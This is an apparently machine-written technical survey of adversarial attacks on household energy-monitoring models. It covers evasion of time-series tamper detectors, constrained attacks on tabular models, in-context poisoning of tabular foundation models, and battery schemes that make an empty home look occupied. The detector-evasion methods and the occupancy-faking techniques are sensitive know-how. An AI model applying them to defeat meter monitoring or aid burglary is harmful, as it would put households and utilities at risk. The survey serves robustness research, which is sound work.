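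where $L$ is the classifier's loss and $D(x')$ is the detector's estimated probability that someone has tampered with the series. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to concealment.

Success is one minus the classifier's F1 score on attacked series, and concealment is one minus the detector's F1 score. Across six datasets and four types of network, the ordinary iterated attack averaged 0.861 for success and 0.239 for concealment. Adding a detector term to the attack's loss lowered success to 0.744 and raised concealment to 0.878. Another way of combining the two losses gave 0.819 for success and 0.800 for concealment. The smooth attack of Pialla and colleagues scored lower than both of these combined attacks on each measure, with 0.618 for success and 0.641 for concealment.

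Two of the six datasets are household recordings. PowerCons contains days of household power readings from the warm or cold half of the year, and FreezerRegularTrain contains the power traces of two freezers, one in a kitchen and one in a garage. For these datasets Sokerin and colleagues give the harmonic mean of success and concealment, which is high only if both are high:

| Combined score | PowerCons, ordinary attack | PowerCons, with detector term | Freezers, ordinary attack | Freezers, with detector term |
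|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.187 | 0.970 | 0.051 | 1.000 |
| Recurrent | 0.376 | 0.379 | 0.076 | 0.944 |
| Convolutional | 0.328 | 0.636 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| State-space | 0.404 | 0.815 | 0.090 | 0.951 |

The detector term helped in nearly every case, but hardly at all against the recurrent network on PowerCons. Evading one detector is weak evidence that an attack would evade another. On the freezer data, the ordinary attack already scored 0.996 against the convolutional network and its detector. Each detector had the same design as the network it protected, so the convolutional detector probably failed where the other three caught almost everything.

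These scores are also optimistic, because the attack used the gradients of the same detector that later tested it, and because Sokerin and colleagues report the best result among many settings. Their iterated attack does not limit the total change to a reading. With step sizes between 0.005 and 0.05, forty steps in the same direction would move a reading by 0.2 to 2 units, compared with the limit of 0.1 that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used. Some edits that the detector misses may therefore be large.

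The method also worked poorly with SimBA, a black-box attack that changes one reading at a time and keeps the change if the classifier becomes less confident. Sokerin and colleagues suggest that SimBA's random changes give the detector no clear pattern to learn. An outsider attacking a household model would usually have only black-box access.

### Training a network to write the edits

Gradient attacks repeat their calculation for every new series. An attacker can instead do most of the computation in advance by training a generator, a second network that outputs perturbations. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, trained an early generator for time series. In their black-box tests, the attacker saw only the labels the target classifier assigned, trained a substitute on them, and then trained the generator against the substitute. This let them attack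 even a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no gradients. They found the classifiers vulnerable on all 42 datasets they tried.

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, train the generator directly against the target. Once trained, it reads a series and outputs a direction for every reading, and the attack moves each reading by the full budget in that direction. An iterated version feeds the edited series back into the generator for up to 20 smaller steps. They allowed changes of 0.3 to 0.4, three to four times the budget of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues. On PowerCons, with 144 readings per series, the attacks changed these shares of the predictions:

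| | Recurrent | Transformer | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.1% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Iterated gradient attack | 11.3% | 67.4% | 88.7% |
| GENADA, single pass | 18.5% | 66.1% | 45.6% |
| GENADA, iterated | 67.4% | 57.2% | 74.4% |

Across three datasets and three target networks, the better version of GENADA beat the iterated gradient attack in three of nine cases. This count slightly overstates GENADA's performance, because Baronov and colleagues report the best of several generator designs. Its clearest win was against the recurrent network on PowerCons, where the iterated attack succeeded on 11.3% of series, fewer than a single-step attack. That low rate looks like a failed search, since GENADA found damaging edits for six times as many series. Someone who had tested only the iterated attack could easily have concluded that the recurrent network was robust.

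GENADA's main advantage is speed. A ten-step gradient attack needs ten forward and backward passes through the target, while GENADA runs its trained generator forward once. Baronov and colleagues found both GENADA versions faster than the gradient attacks. This could help someone who has to edit thousands of streams at once. It matters less in a single home, where readings arrive every few seconds or minutes and a gradient attack would probably finish in time.

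Baronov and colleagues describe the setting as black-box, but training the generator requires the target's gradients. A variant that needs less computation learns to copy stored results of the iterated gradient attack, but producing those results also requires the gradients. This variant did poorly on PowerCons, either because the stored attacks were weak or because 180 training series were too few. The transfer tests by Baronov and colleagues used generators with a different design from the target, which does not show that a generator would work against a target it had never trained on. Karim and colleagues gave their attacker the harder task.

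GENADA did not clearly make attacks harder to notice. Baronov and colleagues judged from plots of the altered series that its perturbations were smoother than the iterated attack's in some cases and more conspicuous in others. They did not test GENADA against a detector, and suggest training the generator to fool one as future work.

### How well detectors catch attacks

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data* (Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues, 2020) proposes a detector for the two attacks that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had used. The detector computes two measures of how chaotic a series is, learns their normal range from unedited series and flags any series outside it. One measure, sample entropy, is based on how often stretches that match for a few readings also match at the next reading. A steady fridge's power signal repeats almost perfectly, so irregular changes of a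 few watts raise its entropy sharply.

Later papers often cite this detector's accuracy as up to 97%, which is its best result on some of the archive's datasets. Averages elsewhere are lower. Kim and colleagues trained detectors on similar measures and caught 86% of one-step attacks and 82% of iterated ones on average, where guessing would score 50%. Their averages cover 55 datasets on which detection beat guessing, so including other datasets might have lowered them. Pialla and colleagues instead trained a small network on the raw series, and it reached only 62% on iterated attacks and 54.5% on smooth ones.

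Kim and colleagues then built an attack to evade their detectors. It reduces the allowed change wherever the series is quiet:

$$\epsilon_t = \frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_{\max}}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the variation within five readings and $\sigma_{\max}$ is its largest value in the series. A flat fridge load would get a limit of zero, while the moment a kettle switches on would get the full budget. The attack enforces this limit through a penalty, so it can exceed the limit when necessary. It changes only the stretches to which the classifier is most sensitive. In one example it fooled a network by changing about 4% of the readings, while the iterated attack changed all of them.

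Average detection fell to 62%. The archive's household datasets gave the following results, with ranges across three types of target network:

| Dataset | What the classifier identifies | Iterated attack detected | Evasive attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | Warm or cold season | 60–79% | 50–52% |
| FreezerRegularTrain | Kitchen or garage freezer | 96–98% | 51–85% |
| LargeKitchenAppliances | Washing machine, dryer or dishwasher | 54–97% | 50–51% |
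| Computers | Desktop or laptop | 55–92% | 50–51% |
| ACSF1 | One of ten appliance types | 61–85% | 52–57% |

On most household data, the detectors did no better than guessing against the evasive attack, and they often performed poorly against the ordinary one. The freezers are an exception, perhaps because a compressor's regular cycle makes small irregularities easier to detect. Washing machines and computers normally change their power draw abruptly, which may hide an attacker's changes to the signal.

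An attacker also has to fool the classifier. Kim and colleagues trained a detector on examples of all the attacks, including their own, and counted the edited series that both got past it and received a wrong label. Against a simple fully connected network, the evasive attack succeeded on 41% of series on average and the iterated attack on 7%. On PowerCons, the gap was wider for that network (47% versus under 1%) but much narrower for the convolutional network (29% versus 17%) and the recurrent network (7% versus 5%). These counts include series that the network would have mislabelled without any attack.

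Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar (2023), in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, report a better detector, 3.65 times faster than earlier ones, on all 85 datasets. They tested it on four standard gradient attacks, none designed to evade detection, so its advantage might not hold against an attacker who adapts to it.

### From test series to a running meter

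Detector tests use equal numbers of edited and unedited series, but in most homes nearly every day's data would be unedited. If a detector with 82% accuracy makes mistakes equally often on edited and unedited data, it will raise a false alarm on 18% of unedited days, or about 66 times a year in each home. Even at 97% accuracy, each home would have about 11 false alarms a year, too many for a utility with a million customers to investigate them all.

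In the benchmarks, the attacker also has the whole series before changing any of it. On a live meter, the attacker would have to change the morning's readings before knowing the evening's. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues test a more realistic condition in their attack on power forecasts, where the attacker works on readings as they arrive, with a limited buffer.

Overlapping windows add another difficulty. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that attacks on forecasting models still compute a separate perturbation for each input, as image attacks do. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) describes a single perturbation that made a classifier of particle-accelerator signals keep giving wrong answers as the window moved through a chosen stretch. This test used only one recorded trace, so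 it shows that such attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed on a meter.

Anyone can check whether an edited image still shows a stop sign, but it can also be unclear whether an edited time series still deserves its original label. Pialla and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier in place of human checking on 22 datasets, and on three of them it assigned all the edited series to a single class. The edits may have changed which class those series really resembled. If an edit removes a boil from a kettle's trace, a model that reports "no boil" has classified the edited trace correctly. The false information came from whoever changed the data, so a more robust classifier would not help.

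The archive's household tasks, such as telling a desktop computer from a laptop or summer from winter, also give little indication of how easily an attacker could fake an empty house or hide an infected camera. Rescaling each series removes its overall power level. If a thief multiplied every reading by 0.6, the rescaled series would not change, so benchmarks on such data cannot measure the most basic form of meter fraud.

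## Benchmarks on tables: attacks that must respect rules between features

The time-series benchmarks give each classifier a whole trace, but many household models receive a short row of summary features. Methods for attacking such rows are well developed, but researchers have tested them mostly on tables about credit, phishing and medicine, so the success rates come from data quite unlike household data.

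### From a trace to a row

Suppose a dehumidifier runs from 18:00 to 18:30, and a smart plug records 90, 90, 270, 90, 90 and 90 watts at five-minute intervals. The average is 120 watts, and 120 watts for half an hour is 60 watt-hours. An attacker who wants the average to read 132 watts has several options:

| Row | Average (W) | Peak (W) | Duration (min) | Energy (Wh) | Start | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
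| Original | 120 | 270 | 30 | 60 | 18:00 | Yes |
| Raise only the average | 132 | 270 | 30 | 60 | 18:00 | No, the energy should be 66 Wh |
| Raise average and energy | 132 | 270 | 30 | 66 | 18:00 | Yes |
| Raise average, shorten the run | 132 | 270 | 27.3 | 60 | 18:00 | No, durations come in five-minute steps |
| Add 12 W to every reading | 132 | 282 | 30 | 66 | 18:00 | Yes |

An image attack moves every column separately, so it will almost always break the rule that energy equals average power times duration.

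These rules constrain only an attacker who edits the finished row. An attacker who edits the trace before the program computes the features, as in the last line of the table, automatically gets a consistent row because every column comes from the same altered readings.

### The Constrained Adaptive Attack

The standard attack on such tables comes from Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. The attacker first writes down the rules, which can fix a column, limit its range, set its type (such as whole numbers only) or relate it to other columns. The attack then turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows as the row moves away from it. For the row with only its average raised, a natural penalty is the gap between the stated and implied energy, |60 − 132 × 0.5| = 6. The attack subtracts the penalties from the model's loss and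 tries to make the result as large as possible:

$$L'(x) = L(x, y) - \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}_i(x)$$

It proceeds as follows:

1. It starts once from the original row and once from a random row within the budget.
2. It moves the row in the direction that raises $L'$, carrying over part of the previous step, and scales the change back if it exceeds the budget.
3. It repairs the row by recalculating any column that a rule defines by a formula. In the example, it sets the energy to 66 watt-hours.
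4. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised $L'$, or if the best value so far has stopped improving.
5. If no valid row has fooled the model by the end, a genetic search called MOEVA takes over. It breeds a population of altered rows, favouring those that lower the probability of the correct label, stay close to the original and break few rules.

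The search is needed partly because repair can make a helpful change harm the attack. Suppose the score for the wrong label rises by 0.02 for each extra watt of average power and falls by 0.10 for each extra watt-hour of energy. An attacker following the gradient one column at a time would raise the average power. But the repair then adds half a watt-hour for every extra watt, so the score changes by 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03 per watt, and the attacker should have lowered the average instead. A genetic search avoids this problem because it compares whole rows and needs no gradient.

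### Results on four tables

Simonetto and colleagues attacked five types of neural network on four tables, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. They altered only rows from the class that matters most in each table, such as phishing addresses or botnet traffic. The percentages are the shares of those rows that the networks still classified correctly, from the weakest network to the strongest:

| Table | Rules between columns | No attack | Gradient steps only | Full attack |
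|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 14, linear | 92.5–94.4% | 10.9–72.6% | 8.9–58.0% |
| Credit applications | Non-linear | 66.4–69.5% | 0.2–55.5% | 0.0–53.6% |
| Intensive-care patients | 30, linear | 72.3–79.7% | 10.2–65.1% | 5.3–63.8% |
| Botnet traffic | 360, linear | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% |

On the botnet table, the gradient steps failed, and the search at its normal length of 100 rounds barely affected three of the five networks. One of those three still classified 94% of the rows correctly after 100 rounds but got every row wrong after 1,000. A tester who stopped at 100 rounds could easily have concluded that the rules protected it. The other two networks resisted even the longer search.

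For comparison, Simonetto and colleagues ran LowProFool, an older gradient attack that ignores relationships between columns. Over all four tables, it found valid, successful edits for 3 rows, while the new gradient steps found them for about 6,700. The researchers counted every rule-breaking row as correctly classified, so these results show that LowProFool rarely produces a valid row, but not how often its invalid rows would fool a system that doesn't check the rules.

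The attack was the strongest of its kind in 2024, and later work has mostly applied it to new models or simplified it. According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, 13 of the 19 published gradient attacks on tables adapt methods made for images. FENCE, an attack with a more specific design, groups related columns, changes the column with the largest gradient, and then updates the columns that depend on it.

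Not all recent tools test relationships between columns. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* introduces AURORA, a tool that rounds values to whole numbers where necessary and ensures that each category field has exactly one value. Its tests for invalid rows check only categories, so a row with 132 watts, 30 minutes and 60 watt-hours would pass, even though 132 watts for 30 minutes is 66 watt-hours.

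### Seven properties of an inconspicuous row

Obeying the rules is only one part of looking normal. He, Ouyang and colleagues give names and tests to the seven properties of an imperceptible change. Applied to the dehumidifier row, they are:

| Property | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | How large is the change? | +12 W and +6 Wh |
| Sparsity | How many columns changed? | Two |
| Deviation | How unusual is the change, given how the columns vary together? | More energy with the same peak may be rare |
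| Sensitivity | How large is each change compared with the column's normal variation? | 12 W is a lot if the average normally varies by 4 W |
| Immutability | Did fixed columns stay fixed? | The plug's identifier is the same |
| Feasibility | Is every value possible? | The duration is not negative |
| Interdependency | Do related columns still agree? | 132 W for half an hour is 66 Wh |

They used these properties to compare five gradient attacks on tables about income, credit, reoffending, diabetes and breast cancer. The best success rates nearly match each model's ordinary accuracy. For example, logistic regression classified 85.3% of the income rows correctly, and the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 84.95%. The attack probably flipped almost every prediction, which also corrected the rows the model had originally got wrong. If so, the perturbation budget was too large to distinguish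 between the stronger attacks.

Less conspicuous edits succeeded less often. Against a neural network on the income table, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 84.65% of rows, with an average Euclidean change of 0.57. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, had an average change of 0.19 but succeeded on 45.19% of rows.

On the two tables with only numerical columns, every attack changed nearly all columns. Most household features are numerical too, so these attacks would probably change average, peak, duration and energy together, with nothing to keep them consistent. In the reoffending table, DeepFool, which pushes a row just across the model's nearest decision boundary, changed one man's age from 80 to 18 but left his age group as "greater than 45".

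LowProFool also did much better in this comparison, with success rates of 73% to 98%. Its rows did not have to obey rules between columns, and its edits were larger, with average Euclidean sizes of 0.60 to 1.71. Its failure under Simonetto and colleagues' conditions may therefore be due as much to their limit of 0.5 on edit size as to the rules.

### Searching only among plausible rows

Writing down every rule takes expert knowledge. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* instead trains a model, a variational autoencoder, to learn what ordinary rows look like. Its encoder compresses a row into a code $z$ of 8 or 16 numbers, and its decoder turns a code back into a row. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the code and looks for the one that minimises

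$$\lambda \max\Big(f_y(\tilde{x}) - \max_{i \ne y} f_i(\tilde{x}),\, 0\Big) + \|\delta\|_2^2, \qquad \tilde{x} = \mathrm{decoder}(z + \delta)$$

Here $f_y$ is the target model's score for the correct label and $f_i$ is its score for another label. The first term becomes zero once a wrong label scores as high as the correct one, and the second keeps the code close to the original. Because the decoder was trained on real rows, it should turn nearby codes into plausible rows.

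The results against a simple neural network were as follows, where an outlier is a row that a statistical test places outside the normal data:

| Table | One-step attack: fooled | One-step attack: outliers | Plausible-row search: fooled | Plausible-row search: outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.8% | 78.2% | 51.0% | 16.5% |
| Phishing | 94.6% | 100% | 98.0% | 17.8% |
| Credit | 98.7% | 78.0% | 9.4% | 0% |
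| Electricity prices | 59.6% | 0% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Pen strokes | 77.0% | 0% | 90.8% | 5.5% |
| Forest cover | 92.4% | 100% | 88.7% | 36.1% |

On the phishing and forest tables, every row from the one-step attack was an outlier, so the plausible-row search is a clear improvement there. On the electricity-price and pen-stroke tables, which have almost no category columns, the one-step attack produced no outliers. Household data is more like the data in those two tables, so the search might not make attacks on it harder to notice.

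The outlier test also favours the search, because it measures distance within the same autoencoder that the search uses. The published formula looks too lenient too, because it compares the Mahalanobis distance with a cutoff meant for its square. For an eight-number code, that cutoff is 15.5, but the limit on the distance itself should be about 3.9. If the experiments followed the formula, they counted many unusual rows as normal.

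An autoencoder also learns arithmetic rules only approximately. It might produce a row with 131 watts, 30 minutes and 64 watt-hours, which looks ordinary but is off by 1.5 watt-hours. The repair step from the Constrained Adaptive Attack would fix this. A shortage of data is harder to overcome. The credit table has only 1,000 rows, too few to train a good autoencoder, and the search succeeded on 9.4% of them. A kettle that boils four times a day produces about 1,460 rows in a year, so an attacker with data from one home might have the same problem.

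### Tree ensembles

He, Ouyang and colleagues left out XGBoost, a popular method for tables, because their attacks need gradients. XGBoost and random forests combine many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the columns. Suppose one tree tests whether the average exceeds 125 watts, another tests whether the energy exceeds 64 watt-hours, and the label changes only if both conditions are true. For the original dehumidifier row, raising the average from 120 to 121 watts changes neither result, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. At 125 watts the first result switches abruptly, and the gradient doesn't exist. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026) adds tree ensembles to an intrusion detector on the grounds that they give gradient attacks little information.

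But an attacker who knows the thresholds doesn't need a gradient. For a half-hour run, an average of 126 watts gives 63 watt-hours and changes only the first answer, while 129 watts gives 64.5 watt-hours and changes both. The attacker can search for the smallest valid edit that crosses enough thresholds. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) credits early work with framing the problem this way and finding tree ensembles highly vulnerable.

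An attacker who sees only labels can find the thresholds by trial and error. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes larger and larger changes to a row until the label switches, then repeatedly halves the gap between the last unsuccessful row and the first successful one. If the dehumidifier's label switches at 160 watts but not at 120, the attacker next tries 140, 130, 125, 127.5 and 128.75 watts, adjusting the energy value to match each time. After these five queries, the attacker knows the threshold is between 127.5 and 128.75 watts. Finally, the attack moves columns back towards their original values as long as the label stays wrong.

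Kazoom and colleagues report success rates above 90% on models ranging from tree ensembles to language models. A high rate is expected because the search keeps widening until the label changes, so the size of the final edits is more useful. Kazoom and colleagues also rank columns by SHAP values, which estimate how much each column contributes to a prediction. Computing these values normally takes many extra model queries, which a fair query count should include.

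Random search can also work if the model returns a probability as well as a label. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) attributes XGBoost's weakness against random search to the flat regions and sudden jumps in the model's output. On a phishing table, XGBoost had a robustness score of 0.372 against one random-search attack, compared with 0.769 for a random forest.

The genetic search in the Constrained Adaptive Attack needs no gradient either. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, used the attack on both kinds of tree ensemble, with these shares of the important class still correct:

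| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |

Attackers can also get around the missing gradient by computing edits on a substitute model. Edits that Djilani and colleagues computed on a neural network called VIME cut the share of the credit table that the random forest classified correctly to 6.5%. This was far lower than the direct search achieved, so that search had evidently missed many edits that work. On the phishing table, edits from the same substitute were much less effective, leaving 80.5% correct.

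### Pretrained models for tables

TabPFN and TabICL are recent neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of artificial tables. Without further training, they can classify a new row by reading a set of labelled rows, called the context. This could suit a home, where a householder might label only a few dozen appliance runs.

Djilani and colleagues tested versions of both on the same three tables:

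| Share still correct | No attack | Gradient steps only | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, credit | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% |
| TabPFN, phishing | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| TabPFN, intensive care | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% |
| TabICL, credit | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| TabICL, phishing | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |
| TabICL, intensive care | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% |

These models were about as vulnerable as XGBoost. TabICL would have seemed fairly robust on the phishing table with gradient steps alone, but the search reduced its accuracy from 82.9% to 20.2%.

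Anyone can download a pretrained model, so an attacker may already have an exact copy of the target's parameters. Only the context is then secret, and how much that secrecy protects the target varies by table. On the credit table, an attacker with the full context cut the share of rows TabPFN classified correctly to 9.2%. An attacker with a tenth of the context cut it only to 46.0%, and one with other rows from the same source cut it to 32.6%. On the intensive-care table, the corresponding figures were much closer, at 30.8%, 36.9% and 35.4%. All these attackers had rows from the target's own dataset, so a burglar with appliance data from other homes would probably be less successful than any of them.

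An attacker who can write to the model's context doesn't have to perturb the input. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) replaced a random context row with an exact copy of the row to be classified, but with the wrong label. Across 30 numerical tables, one such copy flipped on average 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies flipped almost all of them. Copies with the right label flipped almost none, so the false label caused the errors. Rules between columns don't protect against this attack, because the planted row is a copy of a real one.

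In a home, the labelled rows might come from an app that lets people correct its mistakes, and one false correction could act as the planted row. But the attacker has to know the target row in advance, and two runs of a dehumidifier rarely produce identical figures. Alparslan tested only exact copies of the target row. The weakness isn't limited to pretrained models, since a random forest trained on the poisoned rows also flipped its prediction almost every time.

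Cruder manipulations do less harm. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost under eight manipulations on 49 tables. TabPFN had the higher mean score under all eight, although its lead under the most damaging one (0.756 against 0.737) could be due to chance. The manipulations lower overall performance and don't target particular rows, so the results give little evidence of how either model would cope with a determined attacker.

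### The benchmarks closest to a home

The success rates for edited rows come from tables that contain no household power readings or room-sensor measurements. The electricity table holds market data, and the models predict whether the price moves up or down relative to its recent average. The closest table to household data is N-BaIoT, which contains network traffic from internet-connected devices, including some from the malware families Mirai and BASHLITE. Its columns summarise recent traffic much as a household row summarises recent power.

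Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) used N-BaIoT to test XGBoost, TabICL and a newer version of TabPFN than the one Djilani and colleagues attacked, in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. They first removed exact duplicates, which made up 41% of the rows and could otherwise have appeared in both the training and test data. They also dropped a column that alone could separate normal from malicious traffic with 98.9% accuracy. For each target model, they trained a substitute network on the target's output probabilities, used the substitute to compute the edits, and compared those edits with random noise of the same maximum size.

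The budget is measured in standard deviations of each column. At a budget of 0.10, the computed edits fooled XGBoost on 52 percentage points more rows than noise did. TabPFN's largest gap was 54 points at 0.30, and TabICL's was 51 points at 0.50. At 0.05, the edits had almost no advantage over noise against TabICL. Noise alone fooled XGBoost on 26.1% of rows at a budget of 0.50, compared with 64.7% for the computed edits. The attacks on load-monitoring classifiers were not compared with noise in this way.

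Nassiri and colleagues let the attack change all 114 columns with no rules between them. They note that real traffic might not be able to produce the edited rows. Their rates also combine malicious traffic that passes as normal with normal traffic that looks malicious, and only the first kind of error would help someone hide an infected camera.

The repair method should transfer to household rows more easily than any of the success rates. In the dehumidifier row, the energy rule determines one column, but the attacker can still choose the average, the peak and the duration within their limits. If the energy must match a meter total that the attacker cannot change, the attacker can raise the average only by shortening the run. With five-minute steps and a fixed total of 60 watt-hours, the nearest option is 25 minutes at 144 watts, which raises the average by twice as much as the attacker wanted.

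## Experiments that change the real electrical load

In the benchmark experiments, attackers alter readings that a sensor has already produced. A householder with a battery can instead change the load itself, which the meter then measures correctly. Nobody has to break into the meter or the utility's database, and the readings agree with the meter's running total. However, the equipment limits which changes the householder can make.

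Suppose the house draws $d_t$ watts at time $t$ and the battery adds $b_t$, which is positive when it charges and negative when it discharges. The meter records $d_t + b_t$, and the battery has to satisfy

$$|b_t| \le P, \qquad E_{\min} \le E_0 + \sum_{s \le t} b_s\,\Delta t \le E_{\max}, \qquad \sum_t |b_t|\,\Delta t \le B$$

Here $P$ is the power limit, $E_0$ the energy stored at the start, $\Delta t$ the time between readings and $B$ a daily allowance that limits wear. The middle condition, which ignores conversion losses, makes charging and discharging nearly cancel in the long run. He and colleagues had to impose this balance on their digital edits as a separate billing rule.

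These limits work differently from a digital budget. A home battery could change every reading by 30 watts all day. It can also change a reading by several kilowatts, but only for a few hours a day.

Any attack on a live meter has to work without later readings, so the battery could not reliably reproduce the edit that raised the reading before the kettle boiled. But a physical attack is in one respect easier on a power trace than on an image, because the battery's power adds directly to the rest of the household's. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign cannot control the angle or light in which a camera sees it.

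### Levelling the load or faking a busy home

Early battery schemes tried to keep the load from revealing which appliances were in use. Levelling holds the meter reading constant, so when a 2,040-watt kettle comes on, the battery supplies 2,040 watts until the kettle switches off. Three minutes of this takes about 0.1 kilowatt-hours, but an evening of cooking and washing can empty the battery when there is the most appliance use to hide. Stepping needs less storage because it only restricts the reading to a few fixed levels, which hides small changes but leaves large ones visible.

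Chen, Kalra and colleagues report in *Preventing Occupancy Detection From Smart Meters* that neither levelling nor stepping hides whether anyone is home. Levelling with a 6 kWh battery and stepping with a 0.5 kWh one barely affected three of the four occupancy detectors they tried. Their simplest detector computes the mean, variance and range of the power every 15 minutes and marks the home as occupied if any of them exceeds a threshold. It then marks gaps of up to an hour between occupied periods as occupied too. They estimated that the 6 kWh lead-acid battery would cost $708 a year, about half the average US household's electricity bill at the time. Conversion would waste at least 20% of the stored energy.

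Man, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Thwarting Nonintrusive Occupancy Detection Attacks from Smart Meters*, instead used a battery to make an empty home look occupied. When their controller judges that nobody is home, the battery charges in the pattern of a real appliance. When someone is home and using power, it discharges to make room for more charging, at a rate of

$$r_t = (d_t - M)\,\frac{C_t}{C_{\max}}$$

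where $M$ is the detector's threshold for average power, $C_t$ the stored energy and $C_{\max}$ the capacity. With a threshold of 300 watts, a load of 2,300 watts and a half-full battery, the battery supplies 1,000 watts and the meter reads 1,300.

Man and colleagues simulated a 6 kWh battery on a week of recordings from one home. The share of the week that the threshold detector judged occupied rose from 61.31% to 96.95%. This includes the time when people really were home, but a burglar cares about the empty periods. Their published counts give these shares of empty time that each detector judged occupied:

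| Detector | No battery | With battery |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 6% | 91% |
| Support vector machine | 54% | 80% |
| Nearest neighbour | 31% | 79% |
| Hidden Markov model | 9% | 65% |

The controller uses the threshold method to decide when the home is empty, which helps explain why the battery fooled the threshold detector most. The shares are approximate because the counts contain errors. The threshold detector's counts imply that people were home for 75% of the week without the battery and 79% with it, although both figures describe the same week. The hidden Markov model's counts with the battery add up to 104%.

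Masking failed three times during the week because the battery was full. Charging an empty 6 kWh battery can add an average of 250 watts for one day, but the battery then has to discharge, which lowers the readings again. The scheme is therefore better suited to a working day than to a holiday. A motion sensor would still show that the house was empty unless someone also created false sensor events.

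An electric water heater avoids the cost of a battery because it only shifts energy that the household would use anyway. Chen and colleagues simulated a 50-gallon heater that imitated other appliances while the residents were out, and it never ran out of hot water. The occupancy detectors' Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing, fell from 0.44 to 0.045 for the threshold detector but only from about 0.38 to 0.259 for the support vector machine. A heater can add load but cannot return stored energy as electricity, and Man and colleagues note that only about 41% of US households have an electric one. *Load Hiding of Household's Power Demand* (2014) compares a battery with a controllable boiler in simulation and reports that both stopped a disaggregation method from identifying the running appliances.

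### A battery that imitates appliances

In *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy*, Zhang and Mustafa trained a policy to hide individual appliances by deciding when a battery should imitate one. The policy uses a library of ten power traces from real appliances, such as kettles and dishwashers, each lasting 5 to 35 minutes. It can replay any trace by charging the battery, replay it by discharging, or do nothing. Charging makes the meter record an appliance that isn't running, while discharging subtracts the trace from the metered load. The policy chooses based on the current load, the time, the electricity price, the battery's charge and the remaining daily allowance.

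The main experiment simulates an 8 kWh battery that can charge or discharge at up to 4 kW, stays between 10% and 90% full, and may move up to 8 kWh a day. That daily limit allows 80 three-minute charges at 2 kW, which use 0.1 kWh each. The library's traces last longer than three minutes. Replaying a ten-minute trace at 2 kW uses 0.33 kWh, so the battery could do this 24 times a day. It starts the day half full and can take in 3.2 kWh before it reaches 90%, so it has to discharge after nine such charges in a row.

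Zhang and Mustafa wanted the policy to work against attackers whose models they didn't know. They therefore trained a separate model, the probe, to reproduce an hour of ordinary household load after receiving that same hour as input. The policy's reward is the increase in the probe's error:

$$\mathrm{reward} = L\big(g(x+b),\, x\big) - L\big(g(x),\, x\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original load, $b$ the battery's contribution, $g$ the probe and $L$ the reconstruction error. The reward is high when the probe can no longer reconstruct the original load from the masked load.

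This reward may depend only on the size of the battery's change, because a perfect probe would copy its input and $g(x+b)$ would equal $x+b$. The policy would then learn to move as much energy as it could, and any resemblance to appliances would come from the library. Probes with three different network designs gave similar protection, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

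### Six models that had not seen the battery

Zhang and Mustafa tested the policy against six disaggregation models that had played no part in its training. One looks for the combination of appliances that best explains the total, one uses hidden Markov models, and four are neural networks. The root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight, rose by 107% on UK-DALE and 166% on REDD. F1 fell by 79% and 80%. Averaged over the six models, the results for each appliance were as follows:

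| | Error (W) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| UK-DALE fridge freezer | 54 → 82 | 0.78 → 0.14 |
| UK-DALE kettle | 103 → 302 | 0.91 → 0.24 |
| UK-DALE microwave | 115 → 190 | 0.60 → 0.15 |
| UK-DALE toaster | 112 → 221 | 0.80 → 0.11 |
| REDD fridge | 42 → 116 | 0.91 → 0.23 |
| REDD light | 39 → 42 | 0.35 → 0.07 |
| REDD microwave | 59 → 273 | 0.57 → 0.00 |
| REDD sockets, circuit 1 | 26 → 35 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
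| REDD sockets, circuit 2 | 55 → 120 | 0.46 → 0.06 |

The error on REDD rose by 166%, and the microwave accounts for 58% of that increase. Without the microwave, the error would have risen by 94%. The F1 results are more even across appliances, except for one socket circuit that the models could hardly detect even before the attack.

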